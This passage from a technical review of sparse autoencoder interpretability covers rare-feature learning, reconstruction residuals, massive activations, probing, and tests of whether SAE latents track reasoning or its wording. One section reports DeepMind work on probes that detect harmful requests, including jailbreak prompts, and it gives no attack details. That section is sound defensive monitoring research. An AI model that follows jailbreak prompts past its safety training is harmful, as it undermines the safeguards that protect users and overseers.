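Tiling should also be visible in the dictionary, since neighbouring atoms on a finely divided manifold are nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, all those neighbours were dead, so the SAE was not using the pairs to divide up a manifold. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel atoms, but these could be duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues observed partial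 tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, which shows that curved features do take extra latents in a real model, but not that they take most of the dictionary.

### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The most direct measurement in a large language model comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested 100 to 200 concepts per category, each expressible in a single, mostly unambiguous word. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then generated an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

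A concept's chance of having its own latent rose with its frequency, from below 50% for rare concepts to nearly 100% for common ones. This chance reached 50% at a similar frequency in all four categories, slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire). The widest SAE had about 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive, so a concept needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents for the same chance.

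Templeton and colleagues found that the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided when they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents. They suggest a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. The rarest feature to get one of N latents would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The allocation model offers a second explanation. If manifolds use up most of the latents, the threshold frequency is proportional to N^−(1+β). If they don't, it is proportional to N^−(1+α). The measurement therefore suggests that the smaller of α and β is close to zero, but it cannot show which one that is. An SAE that finds new features efficiently and one that spends most of its latents on manifolds could produce nearly the same threshold. (Neither paper draws this comparison.)

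The threshold is approximate for other reasons too. Templeton and colleagues estimated how often a concept appears by searching for its name between two spaces, so their counts include irrelevant uses of words such as "lead". They also trained the SAEs on text similar to the model's training data, so they could not tell whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because the model represents it weakly.

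A model can recall facts for which its SAE has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues caution that the information may still be present when a latent is missing. As in the labrador example, several broader latents might together identify a borough, although the researchers did not test this.

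### Slow learning of rare features

Even when the best dictionary has a latent for a rare feature, training may take a long time to find it. Suppose a latent already fires exactly when its feature is present, but its atom differs from the feature's true direction by an error δ. Each input with the feature moves the atom towards the true direction by an amount proportional to δ, and other inputs do not affect it. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, the average step is proportional to pδ, so the error shrinks as exp(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A feature present on one input in 10,000 therefore takes a thousand times as long to learn as one present on one in ten.

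Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a general version of this result for dictionaries whose features overlap and fire together. If the most common feature fires R times as often as the rarest, plain gradient descent with the codes held fixed takes at least R times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. On SynthSAEBench, R is about 800. Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients. In a simplified analysis, Adam reduces the minimum factor from R to its square root, about 28.

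The natural gradient can make a dictionary learn rare and common features at the same speed. It rescales each update according to how much it would change the probabilities the model assigns to data. Updating a rarely used atom changes them very little, so that atom gets a larger step. In the single-feature example, this divides the update by p, which makes learning speed independent of frequency. The theorem guarantees equal speeds only while the codes stay fixed and the model's prior probabilities of latents firing, alone and together, match those inferred from the data. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

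Vafaii and colleagues built this rule into BeFOND, which revises the code for each input over many steps instead of using an encoder, so a latent that already explains part of the activation suppresses others with overlapping atoms. They tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, so missing features could not be due to too few latents. The table gives the average F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. The final column shows the score after they adjusted the sparsity and learning rate of three standard SAEs and took steps to keep those SAEs' latents alive.

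| Method | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 |
| ReLU with penalty | 0.524 | 149 | not tested |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.726 | 570 | not tested |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | 2 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0.3 | not tested |

BeFOND did best, but the natural gradient does not explain the whole difference. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, scored 0.824 without it. The adjustments more than doubled Matryoshka's score and nearly quadrupled that of JumpReLU, which had lost about half its latents. Much of the standard SAEs' trouble with rare features therefore came from dead latents and poor settings.

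A comparison of learning rules within BeFOND gives more direct evidence. The version with the natural gradient scored 0.280 on rare features after 1,000 updates, which was higher than either version with ordinary gradients for the dictionary scored after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned the versions separately, so other settings may have contributed to the difference.

Dictionary width also changes which method looks best. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested dictionaries with one latent for every four features, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but detected features poorly. They concluded that it improved the reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. The good result with one latent per feature suggests that this matters less when the dictionary has room for every feature.

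Even the rarest feature in these experiments is fairly common. It fires on one input in 2,000, so a training run of 200 million samples includes it about 100,000 times. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold frequency for a concept to get its own latent was about 6,000 times lower than one in 2,000. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times even in a training set of eight billion tokens, and no learning rule could make up for the missing examples.

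The tests on a real model did not measure rare features separately. Vafaii and colleagues widened the dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B. BeFOND's accuracy at detecting known concepts with one latent rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each gained about 0.006. BeFOND's larger gain could mean that it makes better use of the extra latents for rarer concepts, but it could also come from its iterative inference. BeFOND also took about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

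### Making rare concepts more common

Changing the training data can raise a concept's frequency. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) continue training a general SAE on text from one subject. In the allocation model, this raises pᵢ for every feature of that subject. If physics makes up a thousandth of the original text, a concept found only in physics becomes a thousand times as common when the SAE trains on physics alone.

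For physics, they used a sample of about 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText. They continued training an SAE with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma 2B on this text, and compared it with a copy trained further on all of OpenWebText. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent's atom most strongly promoted in the model's output. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare words in physics papers. This test is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

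Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Instead of the average loss over a batch, they minimised

(1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss)),

where a larger t gives more weight to the inputs with the highest loss. Suppose that 99 common inputs each have a loss of 0.1 and one rare input has a loss of 1. With the ordinary average, each input has 1% of the influence on the next update. With t = 10, the rare input has about 99%. In their experiments this "tilted" loss improved coverage of rare words further. Its latents also tended to respond more broadly, which helps to detect a rare concept but makes it harder to intervene on that concept alone. The loss also gives priority to any input that the SAE reconstructs badly, whatever the reason, so it would emphasise corrupted text as readily as a rare idea.

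Muhamed and colleagues used specialised SAEs, without the tilted loss, to remove gender information from a classifier of professions. The classifier had trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They switched off the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. General SAEs raised this accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and specialised SAEs raised it to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier almost eliminated the difference, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%.

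The advantage was much larger with SAEs an eighth as wide. General SAEs then reached only 57.1% after retraining, compared with 88.5% for the specialised ones. This fits the idea that a narrow dictionary has to leave out concepts that are uncommon in its training data. But gender is not a rare concept, so the test is better evidence about the effect of limited width than about the effect of rarity.

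### A rare attribute in bird images

Another way to check which concepts get latents is to compare latents with human annotations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2, and matched each attribute to the latent, or group of up to three latents, that best predicted its label.

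In a TopK SAE with 256 latents, the four images that most activated the latent matched to brown upperparts all showed that attribute, and the same was true for cone-shaped bills. For purple underparts, none of the top four images showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to how few of the photographs show purple underparts. But this is a single example, and the SAE had fewer latents than there were attributes, so it could not have given each attribute its own latent.

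A concept can also seem to be missing when latents match only part of it. The latents for orange upperparts responded to orange birds, but three of the four top images lacked the label because the orange was on the underparts. The SAE had represented the colour without its position. Across all the attributes, simple classifiers trained with labels on the image models' outputs did much better than the matched latents, so on average those outputs contained information about the attributes that no small group of latents captured.

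Adding latents did not reliably help. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for the bird photographs, the matches between latents and labels improved up to a width of 2,048. Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. The SAEs did best on this test at small widths and became much worse as width increased. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, reconstruction of unseen bird photographs also got worse with width, which suggests that the additional latents were fitting peculiarities of the training images.

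## What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a wide dictionary rarely reconstructs an activation exactly. The residual, x − x̂, could contain rare concepts that have no latent, which a wider dictionary might recover. It could also contain variation within a category that is spread too thinly to pass the sparsity threshold, as in the model of Ma and colleagues. Some of the residual could be noise that the language model does not use, or error from the SAE giving its latents the wrong values.

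### Predicting the residual from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the residual a linear function of x can predict. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 tokens of text. For each SAE, they used 150,000 activations to fit the matrix that best predicted the residual from x, then tested it on the rest.

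The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE (about half, according to the abstract). The residual's squared length was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the entries of x explained 70% to 95% of its variance (over 90%, according to the abstract).

If an SAE reconstructs nothing along a direction, the residual along that direction equals the activation's component there, so a matrix can predict it perfectly from the activation x. Errors from latents that wrongly switch on or off change abruptly with x, and no matrix can predict them fully. Engels and colleagues therefore divide the residual into linear error, which the matrix predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. The predictions had a cosine similarity with x of only about 0.5, so linear error is not just the shrinkage of latents, which would make the predictions point in the same direction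 as x.

Wider SAEs mostly failed on the same contexts as narrower ones. For Gemma 2 9B, a larger SAE's squared error on each token was roughly a constant multiple of a smaller SAE's. In the middle layers, linear error fell as width increased, but nonlinear error barely changed if the number of active latents stayed similar. Extending these trends suggests that some linear error would remain at any width.

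Engels and colleagues treat the residual as the sum of missing features, a dense component and errors introduced by the SAE. The dense component is whatever has no sparse description, such as Gaussian noise. In their account, wider dictionaries capture more of the missing features, the dense component accounts for the remaining linear error, and the introduced errors make up most of the nonlinear error.

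They tested this account on artificial activations, using an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features they knew. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise they added. A similar test built from random directions failed even without added noise. The method therefore depends on how the features are arranged, and nobody knows that arrangement for real activations.

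Other comparisons also suggest that the two kinds of error differ, though not by much. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one residual. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Replacing the one-pass encoder with a search over the same atoms reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main source of nonlinear error.

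Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions, which made the model worse at predicting the next token. Adding back either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is evidence against the idea that the error is mostly noise with no effect on the model's output.

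Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts cannot distinguish missing rare features from fine variation within a category. In the model of Ma and colleagues, with the settings used earlier, a matrix would predict about 90% of the residual's variance along the within-category directions when there are 16 of them, and 99% when there are 64. This calculation is not in either paper. A rare feature without a latent would also leave linear error.

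The residual's length cannot distinguish a rare on-or-off feature from variation spread evenly over 64 directions either. The rare feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length whenever it is present. The spread-out variation also has nearly the same squared length in every example, with a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. The "dog" direction alone would then predict that mentions of dogs have long residuals.

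Changes in linear error with SAE width are more informative. Linear error that disappears in a wider SAE probably came from recurring features, either rare concepts or a common offset such as "labrador". The linear error that remains could be diffuse variation or features too rare for even the widest SAE to learn.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Dorrell approaches the residual from the other side, by asking what a dictionary could leave there and still be optimal. Take a direction in the residual, and let s be the amount of it in each input minus its average, with variance σ². If θ is the angle between this direction and a latent's atom, then at an optimum

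−cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of λs/(2σ²) on inputs where the latent is off.

The condition comes from adding a small multiple of s to the latent. This lowers the squared error if the atom points partly along the missing direction. But s is negative on some inputs, and a latent that is off cannot go below zero, so the latent also needs a small increase on every input. This increase adds to the sparsity penalty. The dictionary can be optimal only if the extra penalty is at least as large as the reduction in error. The same must hold for subtracting s.

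A larger λ increases the extra penalty, which loosens the condition. Suppose a missing feature has strength 1, occurs on 1% of inputs and is independent of the latent. The feature can stay in the residual if its cosine similarity with the latent's atom is at most about 0.25 when λ = 0.5, or about 0.5 when λ = 1. A dictionary can therefore leave out a feature that varies widely while each latent is off, as long as no atom's direction is too similar to the feature's.

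This fails for "labrador" if the dictionary has a "dog" latent. As with pairs of latents, the permitted range shrinks to a single point, because s takes only one value when "dog" is off. A "dog" atom perpendicular to the labrador direction does not satisfy the condition. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary must fold "labrador" into "dog", even if the network represents the two in perpendicular directions.

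Folding preserves very little information about the breed. Suppose that one dog in ten is a labrador, that the "dog" and "labrador" directions have length 1, and that λ = 0.5. If the dictionary has only one atom for dogs, the loss is lowest when that atom tilts about 6.5 degrees towards "labrador". The latent is then 0.86 on labradors and 0.74 on other dogs. The reconstructions of both groups point in exactly the same direction and differ only in length, so a labrador looks like a slightly stronger mention of any dog. (These figures come from applying the loss to the example, not from Dorrell's paper.)

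Diffuse variation is different because it is symmetric. In the Gaussian model, each direction of variation averages zero among dogs and is absent elsewhere, so s is zero whenever "dog" is off. The condition then requires cos θ = 0, which the perpendicular directions in that model satisfy. The dictionary can leave this variation in the residual whatever the value of λ. A one-sided offset that recurs has to affect the "dog" atom, but small symmetric differences do not. (Dorrell does not discuss this case.)

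Dorrell also tested this condition on unfamiliar text. The clearest violations were again in computer code, and involved latents that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web pages. The SAE had left structure in the residual that an optimal dictionary for code would have captured.

### When one direction dominates the score

Researchers usually summarise the residual by the share of variance it leaves unexplained. This can be misleading when one direction has most of the variance, as in the models with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

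total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

In Qwen2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance even though they missed 33% of the remaining 0.1% or so. Across the models, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

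The dominant direction also distorts tests of which latents matter. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their size, so an SAE can reconstruct the component along this direction from several atoms whose perpendicular components cancel. For example, two unit-length atoms that lie 80 degrees on either side of the direction can reconstruct a component of length 1 exactly if both latents equal 2.88. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves a squared error of 8.3, because nothing cancels the other's perpendicular component. Each latent therefore appears very important when a researcher removes latents one at a time, even though another training run could use a completely different pair.

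Delisle and Tan ranked latents in GPT-2 by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 in a random sample of 50.

Their correction, called bypass, removes the dominant direction from each activation before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of latents that reappeared in another run, with and without bypass.

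| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Top 50, standard | Top 50, bypass | All latents, standard | All latents, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

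Bypass made the most important latents much more reproducible, but in most models it had little effect on the dictionary as a whole. A simpler change, excluding latents partly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, gave similar results without retraining. Another simple change, adding a penalty on latent size to TopK, raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

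In Qwen2.5-7B, bypass also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%, compared with 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAE for Qwen had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on atoms partly aligned with that direction. Massive activations therefore explain why the missing variance did not show up in the usual score, but outside Qwen they account for little of that missing variance.

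The problem affects some SAEs much more than others. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which Engels and colleagues used, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the overall figure. In Qwen Scope, it was typically about 99 times the overall figure until Delisle and Tan excluded activations of extreme length. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to have produced the main findings of Engels and colleagues.

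### What probes can still detect

Variance explained does not measure whether the missing part is useful. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activations. If a probe does worse on reconstructions than on the original activations, the SAE has removed information that helps detect the property or made that information harder for a simple classifier to use.

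In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE latents. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a person plays basketball. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding latent probes to five standard methods on raw activations improved the results when they used validation data to choose the method.

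With plenty of balanced data, a probe trained on SAE latents scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but using these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Latents also gave no average advantage when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to help in these conditions. SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, whereas width made little difference. This suggests that the limit on active latents removed more useful information than a shortage of atoms did.

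Latent probes often did worse than raw probes when the text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase, so it was closer to a detector for the English expression than for the concept.

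Kantamneni and colleagues found at least one exception, in a grammar dataset that contained mislabelled sentences. They identified these sentences by a majority vote of three language models. A probe using a single latent for ungrammatical text classified them more accurately than a probe on the raw activations. Both probes had trained on the faulty labels, but the single-latent probe had less room to learn the mistakes.

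Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the weak results of latent probes to information the SAE discards. This may be partly right, but a probe limited to 128 latents can also miss information that the SAE keeps but spreads across many other latents. Probing the whole reconstruction separates these explanations, because the reconstruction includes the contribution of every active latent.

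Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained the probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts.

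On familiar kinds of prompt, a probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the raw activations. On unfamiliar kinds, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data. The reconstructions therefore kept nearly all the information needed to recognise requests like those in the training set, but less of what identifies other harmful requests. They may have kept features that merely accompany harmful requests in the training data and lost some of the information about intent itself. The researchers did not examine which directions were missing, so they could not confirm this.

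No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly as well as a probe on the raw activations when the prompts were like those in the training data, but clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, or that its latents may represent misleading clues as clearly as the real signal.

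The comparison may even favour raw probes slightly. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that only the harmless examples in an early dataset contained questions. They removed such clues before training, which probably helped the raw probes generalise. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their data without SAEs.

Lower reconstruction error does not necessarily make latents better at detecting concepts. In 2026, Delisle and Tan compared standard and bypass SAEs on four text-classification tasks, using 20 latents for each. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model, including Qwen2.5-7B, where bypass had removed a third of the error outside the dominant direction. They did not include probes on raw activations, so the test does not show how much information either kind of SAE lost. The tasks were also broad, such as judging sentiment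 or sorting news by topic, and may not depend on fine variation.

### Measuring the variation within a category

None of these studies measured how much of a category's internal variation a reconstruction keeps in each direction, and no other direct measurement has been found. It can't be calculated from the usual scores. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, computes variance explained over all tokens together. If differences between categories make up 90% of the variance, an SAE that captures 99% of those differences but only 30% of the variation within categories would still score 92% overall.

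A direct test could start with several thousand mentions of dogs that the SAE had not seen in training. After removing any direction dominated by massive activations, researchers would use half of the examples to find the main directions in which the mentions differ. On the other half, they would calculate, for each direction v,

retained share = 1 − (variance of v·(x − x̂)) / (variance of v·x).

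They would also measure how accurately the reconstruction preserves the average difference between dogs and other text, which corresponds to the shared direction.

For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the model of Ma and colleagues predicts a retained share of about 81% when the standard deviation along v is λ, 48% when it is λ/2, and 8% when it is λ/4. This fall alone would be weak evidence for the theory, because almost any method that minimises squared error gives priority to directions with high variance. Training SAEs with several values of λ would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the fall moves with the threshold.

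To test whether the variation is diffuse, researchers could generate Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as those from the dog mentions and run them through the same SAE. If the SAE reconstructed the real activations much better, they would probably contain recurring features that the Gaussian ones lack. Similar results for both would support the view that the variation is diffuse.

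The test should also include dictionaries of several widths and labels for each mention's breed. If wider dictionaries divide a category among more latents, the share retained along the directions that separate breeds should rise with width. Differences between mentions of the same breed would be a harder test. If those differences are diffuse, even a much wider dictionary should recover little more of them.

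## Whether latents that mark reasoning follow the reasoning or its wording

Ma and colleagues' model predicts that a sparse code keeps what the examples of a category share and loses most of their differences. When a language model works through a problem in writing, the shared part could be recurring phrases, such as "wait" or "let me check". A latent for these phrases would separate reasoning from other text almost as well as a latent for the reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues ran experiments to find out which kind of latent SAEs contain.

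### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues began with latents that respond more to reasoning than to ordinary text, a common way to look for reasoning latents. The reasoning text came from two collections of chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. One, s1K-1.1, covers 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and the other, General Inquiry, covers about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing. The researchers took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded every latent's highest value in each passage.

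They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation.

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning passage scores higher than a random ordinary one 71% of the time. The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments.

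Ma and colleagues repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones covered both reasoning collections. They used SAEs with 16,384 latents at layers 17, 22 and 27 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, and an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long chains of thought. Six more configurations used Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the last two ranked the latents by other measures.

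This way of choosing candidates could exclude latents that follow reasoning but have a somewhat lower d, because latents for mathematics or for AI-written prose might fill many of the 100 places. The chains of thought differ from the Pile in subject and tone, and language models wrote them. The lists also depended on the collection. In the Gemma 3 models, the lists for s1K and General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 latents, although a latent for reasoning in general should appear on both.

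### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues next tested whether particular words were enough to activate each candidate latent. They found the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning text on which the latent had the highest average activation. They inserted these into ordinary passages in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start or adding a three-token phrase at a random position. For each way, they calculated d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, then kept the largest of the eight values.

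They called a latent token-driven if this d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.5. Latents with a smaller or statistically insignificant effect counted as context-dependent. The table gives the percentage of candidates that reached each level.

| Configurations | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Medium or large (d ≥ 0.5) | Large (d ≥ 0.8) |
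|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12) | 45–90% | 29–75% | 23–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2) | 59–77% | 39–58% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2) | 67–83% | 43–55% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 (4) | 43–56% | 8–20% | 1–8% |
| Gemma 3, other rankings (2) | 95–96% | 77–79% | 59–65% |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% comes from the 14 main configurations and includes weak effects. Excluding weak effects lowers the range for those 14 to 29% to 75%. In the Gemma 2 models, weak effects make up most of the reported sensitivity to wording.

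A weak effect is unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 passages on each side, chance would produce a d of 0.2 for fewer than 1% of latents, even after taking the best of eight attempts. But at a d of 0.2, under the same normal assumption as before, an altered passage would score higher than an unaltered one only 56% of the time.

Average activations can overstate the effect of inserting words on a typical latent. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, with candidates from s1K, inserting words raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. Latents with very large values dominate these averages. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

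The baseline was also unaltered passages rather than passages with random words added. In the same configuration, putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the latents, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the start of the passage, where Delisle and Tan often found massive activations.

Ma and colleagues measured how much of each latent's activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. This share was higher for the General Inquiry candidates than for the s1K candidates at every layer of every main model. If the latents followed wording alone, inserting those tokens should have affected the General Inquiry candidates more, but it affected them less in six of the seven comparisons. One possible reason is that some of their strongest tokens, such as "I" and "to", are already common in ordinary text.

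### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the 364 context-dependent latents in the main configurations, sampling 20 at random from any configuration that had more than 20. They looked for genuine reasoning latents, which they define by three conditions. The latent must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

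Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, ran the search. It examined the passages and tokens that most activated a latent and proposed a pattern the latent might detect. In each round, it wrote five passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent's activation on it exceeded half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the latent.

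None of the 248 latents qualified as genuine, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. Latent 4010 at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, for example, fired on simple arithmetic, such as working out how many stamps Lily has after losing one. It fired just as strongly on a passage that began "First, I need to wipe the table." It did not fire on a paraphrase that subtracted one stamp from six without the words "First, I need to". It had passed the insertion test, probably because that test added fragments too short to contain the whole phrase.

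Some of the false positives are less convincing. A passage for latent 14872 describes someone assembling a bookshelf who works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. The search classified this as text without reasoning, but it contains a plan and a practical inference, so a latent for planning or inference should arguably fire on it.

### How strict the test is

The search allowed up to 50 attempts per latent to produce a false positive and up to 50 to produce a false negative. A pass rate of zero is hard to interpret without running the same search on latents whose meaning is well established, and Ma and colleagues report no such run. Even a good latent for dogs might fail by firing on a passage about leashes and vets, or by not firing when the text describes a dog without naming it. Other latents with clear meanings have similar gaps. For example, the Arabic-script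 latent misses the prefix "al-", and the "living room" latent does not fire on the French phrase.

The definition also requires one latent to cover every way of expressing the reasoning. If a wide dictionary divides reasoning among many latents, each will fail the definition, even if together they preserve the reasoning well. A paraphrase in an impersonal style might turn off one latent and activate another, and the search would miss the second because it tracked only the latent under test. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, represented nonlinearly, or combined with wording in a single latent.

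The experiments fit the prediction that shared cues survive, but they don't test the explanation for it. They don't measure how much variation within reasoning text is lost in reconstruction. The SAEs also have thousands of overlapping atoms, whereas the theorem assumes a small set of perpendicular ones. Even an SAE that lost nothing could give the same result if latents for style separated the two kinds of text better than latents for reasoning did.

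### Steering with the candidates

If a latent represents reasoning, strengthening it might change how well the model reasons. Steering strengthens a latent by adding a multiple of its atom to the activation while the model writes. Ma and colleagues set this multiple to twice the latent's highest value on reasoning text. They steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22 with its top three candidate latents from s1K and tested it on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

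| Test | No steering | Steered with latent 1053 | Steered with latent 0 | Steered with latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Two of the falls on GPQA are large, although the paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored below that when steered with latent 1053 or latent 0, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Steering this strongly may have disrupted the model's writing in general, so the results are weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning.

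Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used the same formula and strength and found improvements. They worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and trained the SAE for it that Ma and colleagues later tested. To choose latents, they first compiled ten words that are common in the model's chains of thought and express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They scored each latent by

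(share of activity near these words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere).

Each share is the latent's average activation divided by the total for all latents. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds to all ten equally. Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 whose activity seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

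Steering with six of these latents improved accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The largest gain came from latent 61104, which raised the AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7%. The average chain of thought shortened from 12,400 tokens to 12,000, so this gain did not come from longer reasoning. Another latent lengthened chains of thought on MATH-500 by 20.5%.

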